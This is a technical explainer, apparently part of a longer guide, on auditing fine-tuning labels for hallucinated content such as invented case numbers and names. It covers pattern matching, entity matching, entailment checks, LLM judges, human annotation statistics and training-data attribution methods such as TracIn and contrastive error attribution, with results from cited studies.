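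### Counting omissions and abstentions

A model can avoid inventing case numbers by never giving any, even when the input contains one. The company therefore has to count four outcomes:

| | Reply gives a number | Reply gives no number |
|---|---|---|
| Input lacks the number | Invention | Correct |
| Input contains the number | Correct if it matches exactly | Omission or needless abstention |

Two separate 2026 benchmarks for extracting records from documents, both called *ExtractBench*, score models in this way. The February benchmark counts a missed value as an omission and a value given for an empty field as a hallucination. The July benchmark gives credit for correctly leaving a field blank.

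Counting wrong answers but not blanks can greatly distort a comparison between models. In *Different Hallucinations calls for Different Solutions*, Pelgrom and Grahn (2025) had two models read 3,000 Swedish receipts. For the shop's organisation number, GPT-4o gave 334 wrong answers and left 17 blank, while the open model ARIA gave 46 wrong answers and left 1,845 blank. Counting only the wrong answers would make ARIA look seven times better. Pelgrom and Grahn excluded receipts that had no organisation number, so their figures don't show how often either model would invent one.

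### How many test cases are enough

A small test set is enough to detect a large effect. With 60 inputs per model, the margin of error for the difference between two rates is at most about 18 percentage points, which is far smaller than the gap Li and Liu found. With 300 inputs, it is about 8 points.

Showing that a model almost never invents numbers takes more cases. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no inventions in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at the usual 95% confidence level, follows from:

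$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model invents no case numbers in 300 test cases, its true rate of invention could still be about 1%. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no inventions. A single invention widens the range. Li and Liu's original model had one in 120 cases, and the 95% interval for its true rate runs from 0.1% to 4.6%. Ten replies to the same message are not ten independent cases, because the model is likely to make the same mistake each time.

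The company should repeat the test after every repair, using the same settings and measuring all four outcomes. It should also keep a second set of inputs for the final check, because if developers choose among many repairs by their results on one test set, the repair they choose will have scored well partly by luck.

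## Checking each label against its input

A program can search 10,000 replies for case numbers in seconds, while two careful readers need minutes for each reply. Simple automated checks find unsupported identifiers well and unsupported names fairly well, but they miss unsupported statements that contain neither. In the company's archive, 2,000 of the 10,000 replies explain a delay with a reason that is not in the customer's message, such as a strike at the port. Only a person or model that can judge whether one text follows from another will find these.

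### Searching for identifiers

A program uses pattern matching to extract every string in the label that looks like an identifier, a date or an amount, then searches for it in the input. For the case numbers, the pattern is eight digits, with or without spaces or hyphens between them. If a reply contains 48210937 and the message doesn't, the program flags the pair.

Before comparing, the program has to put both texts in the same format. It deletes spaces and hyphens inside numbers, so that "4821 0937" matches "48210937", and converts dates to one form and quantities to one unit, so that "May 3" matches "3 May" and "1.5 kg" matches "1500 g". A date like 03/05 stays ambiguous because an American customer reads it as March 5 and a British one as 3 May, so the program needs the customer's country or has to accept both readings. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, matched dates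 this way when they replaced personal details in a collection of 400,000 scanned documents. Their software treats "4/12/50" and "April 12, 1950" as the same date of birth and gives them the same replacement.

Finding the strings can be harder than comparing them. Larson and Leach tested four programs that detect personal data on 1,773 documents from the collection. Recall for US Social Security numbers was 97% for Presidio, 93% for Google's program, 77% for Amazon's and 70% for Microsoft Azure's. The programs missed numbers because they look for a keyword such as "SSN" nearby, and some forms put the keyword in a column heading far above the number or omitted it. An audit can avoid this problem by extracting every long number, whatever words surround it, and ignoring a list of harmless ones such as the company's own phone number.

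The search works best for strings that almost never match by accident, such as eight-digit numbers. It is less reliable for short strings, since the "2" in "within 2 working days" matches an order for 2 kettles. The program also can't check what a number refers to, so it passes a reply that gives the customer's order number as the case number. It raises false alarms over values that the agent worked out, such as "nine days late" when the message gives both dates. For tool calls, the program should extract the arguments first and compare them one by one.

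### Matching names

Names have no fixed pattern, so the program first needs a named-entity recogniser, a model that marks people, places and organisations in a text. Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, used one to check the labels of three news datasets against their articles. They counted a name as supported if any part of it, other than common words such as "the", appeared in the article, so "Obama" in the article supports "Barack Obama" in the label. They deleted any label sentence that contained an unsupported name, and dropped the whole pair if no sentence was left.

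| Dataset | Names in the labels that the articles contain | Training pairs before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 96.5% | 287,112 | 286,791 |
| Newsroom | 90.6% | 922,500 | 855,975 |
| XSum | 79.0% | 203,540 | 135,155 |

They then fine-tuned BART on the original and the filtered labels. Filtering raised the share of names in its XSum summaries that also appeared in the article from 93.6% to 98.2%. ROUGE-1 fell only from 45.6 to 45.4, although the training set was a third smaller. In one summary, the model trained on the original labels compared coffee drinkers in Italy and the Netherlands with "those in the UK", which the article never mentioned. The model trained on the filtered labels left out the comparison. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022) also reports a higher share of supported names on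 every dataset after filtering.

However, Nan and colleagues used the same matching rule to clean the labels and to count the errors, so both steps miss the same invented names. For example, "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin" would pass if the article mentions Zac Goldsmith, because the rule accepts a match on "Zac" alone. A rule that required the full name would catch Goldwin, but it would also flag "Barack Obama" whenever the article only calls him "Obama".

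The choice of rule can change the result considerably. Nan and colleagues found about 0.15 unmatched names per CNN/Daily Mail label, so at most 15% of the labels can contain one. *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (2021) reports that around 30% of labels in the same dataset contain entities missing from the article.

Even loose matching raises false alarms, such as flagging "Holland" when the article has "the Netherlands", or "the Prime Minister" when the article contains only the person's name. A table of aliases and titles fixes many of these cases. The auditor also has to decide whether inferred names count as supported, such as the country in "San Francisco, USA" when the article mentions only the city. Nan and colleagues avoided a similar problem by ignoring dates, times and numerals, whose formats vary too much. An auditor therefore also needs the pattern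 search to check identifiers and dates.

Nan and colleagues checked their matching by hand on 10 labels and found no errors, but with so few labels, the true share with a matching error could still be as high as 26%. Their filter removed 34% of the XSum training pairs, while the annotators used by Maynez and colleagues agreed on added material in 73% of the test labels. If the training labels are similar, the filter missed more than half of the faulty ones, even if every pair it removed was faulty.

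### Entailment checks, sentence by sentence

An entailment check can assess sentences that contain no name or number for a program to look up, such as "A strike at the port delayed your kettle." It uses a model trained to score whether one text follows from another. The auditor gives the model the input and one sentence of the label at a time, because a single unsupported sentence among ten supported ones may barely change a score for the whole reply.

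Obaid ul Islam and colleagues cleaned their chart summaries with BART-MNLI, a general entailment model with no special training on charts. They gave it each chart's title, axis labels and values as text, and it scored every sentence of the summary from 0 to 100. They deleted sentences that scored below 30.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues checked 100 of the cleaned summaries by hand and found that 69 were correct. The mistakes were hard to detect from the scores, which averaged 89 for entailed sentences and 8.7 for the others, so they concluded that a slightly different threshold would not help much. The entailment model may have made these errors because it was trained on ordinary prose, while a chart written out as text is mostly numbers.

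The cleaning still helped. Of 50 summaries by a model trained on the cleaned labels, four contained unsupported information, compared with 18 for the model trained on the original ones. In a separate evaluation, 25 paid raters judged 50 summaries from each model:

| | Original labels | Cleaned labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with outside information | 38% | 17% |
| Summaries with correct values | 56% | 76% |
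| Informativeness (out of 5) | 3.8 | 3.6 |

For a chart about road rage, the first model added that everyone in the survey had a valid US driving licence, which the chart didn't show. The second model, trained on the checked labels, included only information from the chart. The difference in informativeness between the models could be due to chance, but 28% of the second model's summaries were only one sentence long. The check could delete sentences from the labels but not replace them, so the second model learned from shorter labels.

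Other checks score smaller or larger units than a sentence. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (Guo, Clavel and colleagues, 2022) compared three of them on 2,250 model-written summaries in which people had marked the errors. DAE splits a summary into pairs of grammatically linked words and tests whether the article supports each link. BERTScore measures how closely each word of the summary resembles a word in the article, and BARTScore measures how probable the summary is given the article. DAE was the best at finding statements that the article doesn't support, but was worse at finding wrong relations between sentences.

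Because the three checks had different strengths, Guo and colleagues combined them and dropped every pair that scored in the lowest 25% on any of them. This left 58% of the XSum pairs and 54% of the CNN/Daily Mail pairs. About 42% would have remained if the checks were unrelated, and 75% if they always agreed, so the checks overlap only partly.

The fixed cut-off is a weakness, because it removes at least a quarter of any dataset, however clean the data is. It removed nearly half of CNN/Daily Mail, although the articles in that dataset contain 96.5% of the names in the labels. A company should instead set its threshold using a sample that people have checked. Guo and colleagues also had no human ratings of the models they trained on the filtered data, and three of their five automatic scores were the same ones they had used to filter it.

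### Language models as judges

A large language model can list the claims in a reply, look for evidence for each in the input, and combine the results into a score. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes these steps as the general procedure for detecting hallucinations. It distinguishes judges that output only true or false from those that can also output "not enough information". An audit of labels needs this third option because a reply may mention a strike at the port that the customer's message neither confirms nor denies. The judge should have no access to the web or company records, because it might find there that the strike happened and pass the reply. If the judge has to quote the words that support each claim, a simple program can check that the input contains them.

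The wording of the question affects how well a judge model detects unsupported content. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tests Jev, a model that returns a probability for a verdict, on answers from RAGTruth, whose annotations mark unsupported content. Jev rated a faulty answer as more suspicious than a sound one in 79% of comparisons when given a general question, and in 88% when asked about faithfulness to the source. The study also describes a judge that missed the phrase "which killed 224 people", which an answer had added to the source's content. A pattern search for numbers would have found the figure, so simple checks are still worth running when a judge is available.

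Some developers train models for detection. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a family of detectors first released in 2025. They had GPT-4o insert errors into correct answers and fine-tuned open models on about 90,000 of the resulting examples. The version with 14 billion parameters reached 89.1% accuracy on their own test, compared with 63.1% for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o had also inserted the errors in the test, so the detector had trained on errors of the same kind. On FaithBench, a separate test with summaries, no HAD model exceeded 57.7% balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty texts a detector catches and the share of sound texts it passes, so guessing gives 50%.

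HAD's training data also contained two hallucinated answers for every sound one. Trained detectors tend to reproduce the hallucination rate of their training data, so HAD may flag too many labels in a dataset where only a fifth are faulty.

More recent models do better on errors that other models made unprompted. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested six judges on 2,675 RAGTruth responses, of which 943 contained hallucinations. Five were decision models, which choose between fixed verdicts and give a probability for each but write no text. The sixth, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, is a general language model. Three of the six had almost the same balanced accuracy, between 82.5% and 82.7%, but they made opposite mistakes:

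| Judge | Faulty responses missed | Sound responses flagged | Cost for all 2,675 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 31.5% | 3.2% | $0.09 |
| Jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | $0.22 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | $10.97 |

GPT-6 Luna, another of the decision models, reached only 64.0%, so a recent model isn't necessarily a good judge. These judges gave each response a single verdict without listing its claims. Listing them might have changed the results.

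Liu and colleagues also tried passing the cases where a judge's confidence was lowest to a second and third judge. This raised balanced accuracy by 1.9 to 3.3 points on three of the five types of hallucination they studied, but they chose the cut-offs using the test data. The gain is limited because the decision models are overconfident and their probabilities separate right verdicts from wrong ones only moderately well.

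Judges are worse at locating an error than at noticing that a text contains one. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models on texts with deliberately altered facts. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged about 84% of the texts correctly, and most others 50% to 70%. Almost all the models scored substantially lower when they had to point to the altered words and correct them. They received no source to compare the texts with, so they had to know the facts. In a second test, the models compared a software agent's steps with its instructions and tool results, and the best accuracy was 72% in English and 65% in Chinese. A company that wants to delete only the faulty sentence should therefore measure how often its judge picks the right sentence, as well as how often it flags the right reply.

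Detection results on news and general questions may not carry over to a company's own field. For example, GPT-4 scored low at detecting hallucinated content in clinical summaries.

### Annotation by people

People can follow an argument across several sentences and know what customers usually mean, but they need written rules. Larson and Leach had to write definitions for the 16 document types in their collection, such as "letter" and "form", before they could count wrong labels, because the original release contained none. For the customer-service replies, a short protocol could read:

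- Read only what the model will receive, and do not open the customer's record.
- Mark every name, number and statement that the message does not support, even if it is probably true.
- Accept paraphrases and conclusions that any reader of the message would draw.
- Accept anything on the list of house rules, such as the promise of news within two working days.
- If a case is unclear, mark it as unclear and write down why.

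Two annotators should first check the same replies separately. In *DONKII*, Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2023) had experts look for errors in instruction datasets and settle each case in a roundtable discussion. The discussion helped because even experts sometimes missed crucial details and changed their verdicts, but it left the study without a reliable agreement figure. A company can have both the discussion and a reliable figure if it records the separate verdicts before the discussion starts.

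Agreement in percent can be misleading, because two people who almost always answer "fine" will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, the version for two annotators, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of replies on which the annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each annotator marks 20% of the replies as faulty, they would agree on $0.2^2 + 0.8^2 = 68\%$ by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of 0.69. If each marked only 2%, chance agreement would be 96%, so an observed agreement of 96% would be no better than chance.

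The two annotators who checked the test data for HAD agreed on 80.6% of the examples, but Xu and colleagues do not report kappa. If each annotator accepted about three quarters of the examples, kappa would be only 0.48. A low kappa usually means that the protocol does not settle how to label some cases, as in the study of Wikipedia infoboxes, where kappa was 0.30. The remedy is to discuss the disagreements, add a rule for each recurring kind, and test the revised protocol on new replies.

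The main drawback of human annotation is the time it takes. If two people each spend three minutes on every reply, they need a total of 40 hours for 400 replies and 1,000 hours for all 10,000. Most companies therefore use human annotation to evaluate the faster checks.

### Label-error tools from classification

Developers may already use software that finds wrong labels in classification datasets, where each label comes from a fixed set of categories. A common method is confident learning. A model trains on one part of the data and predicts labels for another, so it is never tested on examples it trained on. If it gives a category other than the given label a probability above that category's threshold, the example counts as a suspected error. The method collects these counts in a matrix with one row for each given label and one column for each true label, then uses the matrix to estimate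 the error rate and select examples to remove. *Confident Learning* (2019) estimates that 645 missile images in ImageNet, a large image dataset, have the broader label "projectile".

*Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) gives the assumption behind the method:

$$p(\tilde{y} \mid y^*, x) = p(\tilde{y} \mid y^*)$$

The assumption is that the probability of a particular mistake in the given label $\tilde{y}$ may depend on the true label $y^*$ but not on anything else in the input $x$. Neither this assumption nor the matrix of these probabilities suits free text. Almost every customer-service reply is unique, so the matrix would need thousands of rows with one example each. The faults also depend on the input, since only customers with a late parcel receive an unsupported reason for the delay. A company could create two fixed categories by sorting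 its replies into "supported" and "unsupported", but it would then need the annotations it hoped to avoid.

Confident learning can also miss most errors in the kind of data it was made for. Larson and Leach applied it to 40,000 test pages from their collection, where their own review had found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8%. Across eleven models, the method estimated error rates of 2.0% to 6.0%. It found 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels, and 40% to 57% of the pages it flagged were mislabeled. The most accurate model found the fewest wrong labels, possibly because the training labels contained the same mistakes and the model that learned them best agreed with them most often in the test pages. Consistent faults in an archive, such as a case number in 60% of the replies, could go undetected for the same reason.

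Other methods watch how a model's probabilities develop during training, and these are easier to adapt to free text. They also need only one model, while confident learning needs several, as *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) points out. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested four such scores on instruction datasets. The best was the average probability of the label's tokens:

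$$s(x,y) = -\frac{1}{K\,T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P_k(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

$K$ is the number of passes through the data, $T$ is the number of tokens in the label, and $P_k(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to token $t$ of the label in pass $k$. The minus sign gives suspicious labels a high score. To measure how well the score puts faulty examples at the top of the list, Weber-Genzel and colleagues used average precision, which is 100% for a perfect ranking and equals the share of faulty examples for a random one:

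| Dataset | Random ranking | Average probability, best model size |
|---|---|---|
| P3, with errors inserted on purpose | 50.0% | 84.3% |
| Super-Natural Instructions, natural errors | 34.9% | 48.1% |
| Alpaca, natural errors | 45.1% | 55.4% |

The method found inserted errors well but was only 10 to 13 points better than chance on natural ones. Weber-Genzel and colleagues left hallucinations out of their list of error types because they thought the subject important enough for separate work. The closest type on their list is inputs that lack the information needed for the task. The method reached 72.2% on this type in Alpaca, against 48.0% by chance, but there were only 13 examples.

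Token probabilities should in principle help with checking case numbers, because a model assigns a number high probability when it can copy it from the input and low probability when it can't. But averaging over all the tokens hides most of this difference. If a reply has sixty tokens with a probability of 0.9 and eight digits with 0.1, the digits lower its average only from 0.90 to 0.81, and a correct reply with unusual wording can score just as low. In tests by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, using the lowest probability in each label instead was hardly better than chance, perhaps because almost every text contains at least one token that is hard to predict.

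### A worked audit

Suppose the company has a checker for unsupported delay reasons that catches 90% of the faulty replies and wrongly flags 10% of the others:

| | Flagged | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty replies | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Sound replies | 800 | 7,200 | 8,000 |
| Total | 2,600 | 7,400 | 10,000 |

Of the 2,600 flagged replies, 69% are faulty. Among the 7,400 that the checker passes, 2.7% are still faulty, down from 20%.

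In practice, the company doesn't know these rates in advance and has to estimate them. It draws 400 replies at random and has two people check them. If they find 80 faulty replies, the estimated share is 20%, with a 95% margin of error of:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{400}} \approx 3.9 \text{ percentage points}$$

The company then runs the checker on the same 400 replies. If it flags 72 of the 80 faulty ones, its recall is 90%, give or take 6.6 points. If it flags 32 of the 320 sound ones, its false-alarm rate is 10%, give or take 3.3 points. The recall estimate is less certain because it depends on only 80 replies. If recall is at the low end of its range, about 330 faulty replies would remain in the archive instead of 200.

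These rates also correct the checker's own count. It flags 26% of the archive, which overstates the problem. If $q$ is the share of replies it flags, $r$ its recall and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the true share of faulty replies is:

$$\pi = \frac{q - f}{r - f} = \frac{0.26 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = 0.20$$

The company can use this formula on next year's archive without annotating it from scratch, as long as the replies are of the same kind. But the precision of the flags will change with the share of faulty replies. If only 2% of next year's replies are faulty, the checker will catch 180 of the 200 faulty ones and flag 980 sound ones, so fewer than one flag in six will be correct.

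The three judges with similar balanced accuracy would give this archive very different results. If their error rates were the same as on RAGTruth, the outcome would be:

| Judge | Replies flagged | Faulty among the flagged | Faulty among the kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 1,626 | 84% | 7.5% |
| Jev | 2,740 | 58% | 5.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 4,186 | 45% | 2.0% |

If the company deletes every reply that GPT-6 Sol flags, it gets the cleanest archive but loses 2,304 sound replies. Having people review the flags instead would save those replies, but they would have to read 4,186 flagged replies. With Perplexity Decider, they would read far fewer, but 630 faulty replies would stay in the training data.

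After the repair, two people should check a second random sample, drawn only from the replies that the checker passed. If the estimates are right, about 11 replies in a sample of 400 would be faulty, so the estimated share of faulty replies remaining would be 2.7%, plus or minus 1.6 points. Running the same checker again can't replace the human check, because it has already passed all 200 of the remaining faulty replies.

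## Tracing an invented name back to training examples

An audit looks for faults in the labels, whereas training data attribution starts with a few of the fine-tuned model's errors and estimates which training examples made them more likely. The developer can then delete or repair those examples and train again. The main advantage is that nobody has to describe the fault in advance. *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models* (Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto, 2022) used between five and 20 errors to search whole datasets, and is still the most direct test of the idea on invented names.

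### Influence functions and TracIn

Researchers could measure an example's effect by retraining the model without it and checking whether the error becomes less probable. Testing each of 10,000 replies this way would take 10,000 training runs, so they estimate the effect from gradients instead. A gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter.

Influence functions, an idea from the statistics of the 1970s, estimate what would happen if one training example counted slightly more. Let $e$ be an observed error, meaning an input together with the model's wrong output, and let $z$ be a training example. The score is:

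$$S_{\text{inf}}(e,z) = \nabla\ell(z;\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(e;\theta)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $\nabla\ell$ is its gradient, and $\theta$ is the parameters of the trained model. $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change. It has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 7 billion parameters it has 49 quintillion entries, and programs can only approximate it. A positive score predicts that more weight on $z$ would lower the loss on $e$, making the error more likely.

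Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed a simpler method called TracIn. One training step of size $\eta$ on example $z$ lowers the loss on the error by roughly $\eta\,\nabla\ell(z)^\top\nabla\ell(e)$. TracIn adds up this product over several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

$$S_{\text{trac}}(e,z) = \sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)^\top \nabla\ell(e;\theta_t)$$

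The parameters and step size at checkpoint $t$ are $\theta_t$ and $\eta_t$. Ren's formula for how training on one customer's reply affects another's uses the same kind of approximation.

The derivation assumes that the model trains on one example at a time with plain gradient descent, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) points out that some unusual examples also have very large gradients and get inflated scores.

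### Why these scores do poorly on generated text

Suppose a model summarizing an article about England writes that China has reached the quarter-finals of the Women's World Cup. Only one word is wrong, but every word of the summary contributes to the gradient. Training examples about football tournaments can therefore get high scores even if their labels are correct.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a current small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on made-up facts, such as functions that always return a fixed value. They therefore knew exactly which documents had taught the model each fact, and could check whether various methods found them. When the number of documents per fact rose from one to 50, the share that the gradient method TRAK recovered fell from about 90% to below 10%. This is discouraging for the customer-service archive,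 where 6,000 replies all teach the model to give a case number.

Yu and colleagues traced the failures to two causes. A document's score averages over all its tokens, although only a few of them contain the relevant fact. The usual loss also hides tokens that the model has learned well. If $p$ is the probability the model gives to a token, then:

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

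The expression in brackets on the right is the negative log-odds, another measure of how badly the model predicts the token. When the model gives the token a probability of 0.99, the factor $1-p$ makes the ordinary gradient a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. Tracing with the ordinary gradient can therefore give very little weight to a faulty label that the model has memorised.

Both causes are simple to fix. In one test with 50 documents per fact and many misleading look-alikes, the plain product of gradients recovered 1% of the right documents. Counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised this to 30%, using the log-odds alone raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%.

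*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) raises a more basic objection. Influence functions predict changes in a model's parameters, which do not necessarily correspond to changes in what the model writes.

### Comparing each error with its correction

Ladhak and colleagues changed the question. Lowering the probability of a wrong summary does not guarantee that the right one becomes more likely, because a model can put a sentence in countless other ways. They therefore looked for examples that favour the wrong output *over* a corrected version of it. Their method, contrastive error attribution, has four steps:

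1. Collect a few outputs with the same kind of error, and edit each one as little as possible to correct it. One summary of a newspaper's travel article began "Michael Mewshaw travel article on Naples", although the article did not mention him. The corrected version began "Travel article on Naples".
2. Make two copies of the model from an early checkpoint. Train one for three to five small steps on the corrected outputs, and the other for the same number of steps on the wrong ones.
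3. Measure the loss of both copies on every training example, and subtract.
4. Take the 500 examples with the highest scores and the 500 with the lowest, and train a small classifier to tell them apart. The classifier then scores the whole dataset.

The score in the third step is:

$$S(z) = \ell(z;\theta^{\text{right}}) - \ell(z;\theta^{\text{wrong}})$$

$\theta^{\text{right}}$ and $\theta^{\text{wrong}}$ are the parameters of the two copies. A high score means the label became harder to predict for the copy that learned the corrections, so the label probably has the same fault as the errors.

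For small steps, the score is approximately proportional to the TracIn score for the wrong output minus the TracIn score for the corrected one. The two outputs share nearly all their words, so the contributions of those words mostly cancel, and the difference comes mainly from the invented name.

The classifier is there because scores for individual examples are noisy. Without it, the highest-scoring examples were very often faulty, but accuracy declined once the search had found about half of the faulty examples.

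The calculation also takes less compute than TracIn, which requires a separate gradient for every training example. The contrastive method requires a few training steps, and then each example only has to be run through both copies once.

### Swapped place names

To test the method, Ladhak and colleagues needed a dataset in which they knew which labels were faulty. They found XSum pairs where both the article and the label mentioned England, then changed "England" to "China" in half of those labels. They made three other place-name swaps in the same way. A BART model trained on this data repeated the swaps in summaries of new articles. For each swap, the researchers gave the tracing methods five of these summaries, along with corrected versions that restored the original place name.

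The table gives the average precision of each method's ranking. The keyword search was BM25, a standard program that ranks texts by the words they share with a query.

| Swap | Labels changed | Share of training set | Contrastive method | Keyword search | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England to China | 2,383 | 1.17% | 94.1% | 31.7% | 5.7% |
| Wales to Scotland | 1,881 | 0.92% | 90.3% | 7.7% | 2.7% |
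| Australia to France | 722 | 0.35% | 91.7% | 9.6% | 2.4% |
| London to Belfast | 1,234 | 0.60% | 96.4% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Mean | | | 93% | 13% | 3% |

Most of the improvement came from the corrected versions. On the London swap, average precision was 86.5% without the classifier but only 17.7% without the corrections. Adding the corrections and the classifier to TracIn raised its result from 2.1% to 86.8%, so the method of estimating influence mattered much less than the comparison with corrected versions. The method also worked better from an early checkpoint than from the last one, at 85.7% against 76.9% in one test. This fits the explanation that well-learned tokens contribute little to the gradient.

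However, the test is easier than it looks, because anyone who noticed the invented "China" could have searched for labels that contain the word when the article doesn't. This search would probably have found nearly all of the 2,383 labels, but Ladhak and colleagues did not include it in the comparison.

The contrastive method also did much worse when Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024) repeated the swaps with three 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA2, Qwen2 and Mistral, in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*. They measured how often a method ranks an altered label above an unaltered one, which a random ranking would do 50% of the time. The contrastive method scored 57% to 72%, below the keyword search at 69% to 78%. In the original experiment with BART, it had scored at least 98% on every swap.

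Wu and colleagues blame what the models had learned before fine-tuning. A large model already associates England with many other texts, and this affects the scores. Their own method keeps the comparison with corrected outputs but subtracts the scores from the model before fine-tuning:

$$S_{\text{new}}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_{\theta_i}(z) - S_{\theta_0}(z)$$

$S_{\theta_i}$ is the score after pass $i$ through the data, $N$ is the number of passes, and $\theta_0$ is the original model. The full method reached 82% to 94%. On the England swap with LLaMA2, its result dropped from 93% to 68% without the subtraction and to 85% without the averaging.

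Wu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and settings that suited BART may not suit much larger models. Still, a developer should not expect the 93% average precision from 2022 to hold for a current model without testing it. The developer can do this by altering a few dozen labels and checking whether the method finds them.

### Invented reviewers and restaurant details

Ladhak and colleagues also traced errors that they had not planted. They trained a larger BART model on *New York Times* articles and the summaries in the newspaper's archive. Many of these summaries name the article's author, but the text given to the model does not, so the model learned to add a name without a source for it. When it summarised Peter Marks's review of the play *Snakebit*, it credited the review to Ben Brantley.

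The researchers corrected 20 summaries with invented person names, removed the training examples with the highest scores and retrained the model. For comparison, they trained another model after removing every label containing a person's name that a name-matching program could not find in the article. ROUGE-L, like ROUGE-1, measures overlap with the label but takes word order into account.

| Examples removed | Number | Summaries with invented person names | ROUGE-L |
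|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.05% | 44.54 |
| By name matching | 23,000 | 7.14% | 44.94 |
| By contrastive method | 20,000 | 11.90% | 43.82 |
| By contrastive method | 50,000 | 5.24% | 42.51 |
| By keyword search | 50,000 | 14.81% | 43.67 |
| By TracIn | 50,000 | 17.86% | 41.16 |

The TracIn result serves as a control. Removing 50,000 examples left the rate of invented names almost unchanged, so shrinking the dataset does not by itself reduce it.

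When the two methods removed a similar number of examples, name matching did better than the contrastive method and did not lower ROUGE-L. The contrastive method did better only when it removed 50,000 examples, more than twice as many as name matching. At least 27,000 of those examples had no fault that name matching could detect.

The name matcher did not recognise "Joanne Starkey" and "Jon Pareles" as people, so it kept faulty labels that credited reviews to them. The contrastive method flagged both. After retraining on the name-matched data, the model credited the *Snakebit* review to Stephen Holden, which was also an invented attribution. The model trained after contrastive removal called it a review without naming a reviewer. The same name matcher also counted the errors, so the comparison favours the name filter, and the true rates of invention could be higher for every model in the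 table.

The second dataset was E2E, whose restaurant descriptions often add or omit attributes. With only five corrected descriptions, Ladhak and colleagues reduced the rate of such errors in the model's output from 6.08% to 2.76%, while TracIn reduced it to 5.08%. Removing every example that failed the hand-written rules of Dušek and colleagues reduced it to 1.43%, but writing those rules required studying hundreds of examples. BLEU rose slightly with all three methods.

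The ranking's average precision was only 71.6%. A random order would score 50.5%, because the rules mark about half of the training set as faulty. The contrastive method must therefore have removed many sound descriptions along with the faulty ones. But it also covers omissions, because a correction can add a missing attribute as easily as it can delete an invented one.

### Newer attribution methods

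Research since 2025 has improved the scores but has not made them reliable. Yu and colleagues' remedies also helped on an existing benchmark of facts, where they deleted the highest-ranked training documents and retrained the model. With TRAK, using the log-odds increased the resulting drop in factual accuracy from 8% to 40%. The best result was a 46% drop, from EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian. These experiments traced single-token answers, and an invented delivery promise is harder to trace.

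In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) also compare losses between two adjusted copies of a model. They train one copy for ten steps to make a generated text more likely and the other for ten steps to make it less likely, so nobody has to write a correction. On small GPT-2-style models, this usually identified more influential passages than keyword search did. But without a correction, the method can't single out the one wrong name in a sentence.

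A training example can get a high attribution score without containing the fault. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models on controlled data and found that "influential" examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property the researchers were tracing. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) found a related weakness when they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, the attribution method LESS had an average precision of 63%, which fell to 37% when the harmless examples included safe refusals of similar requests. A classifier that labels each example as safe or unsafe from its text stayed at about 82%.

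The customer-service archive contains many such look-alikes. In some messages, the customer quotes the case number, and the agent rightly repeats it. These replies resemble the faulty ones except that their case number appears in the customer's message. An attribution method could easily flag both kinds, but searching the message for the number separates them.

Jiao and colleagues did find a task where attribution was better than keyword search. They changed names in the training documents, for example replacing Microsoft with Google, so that the model learned false facts and shared words no longer reliably identified the relevant documents. With Llama 3.1 8B, the best gradient method put 63% of the relevant documents in its top 50, compared with 31% for keyword search.

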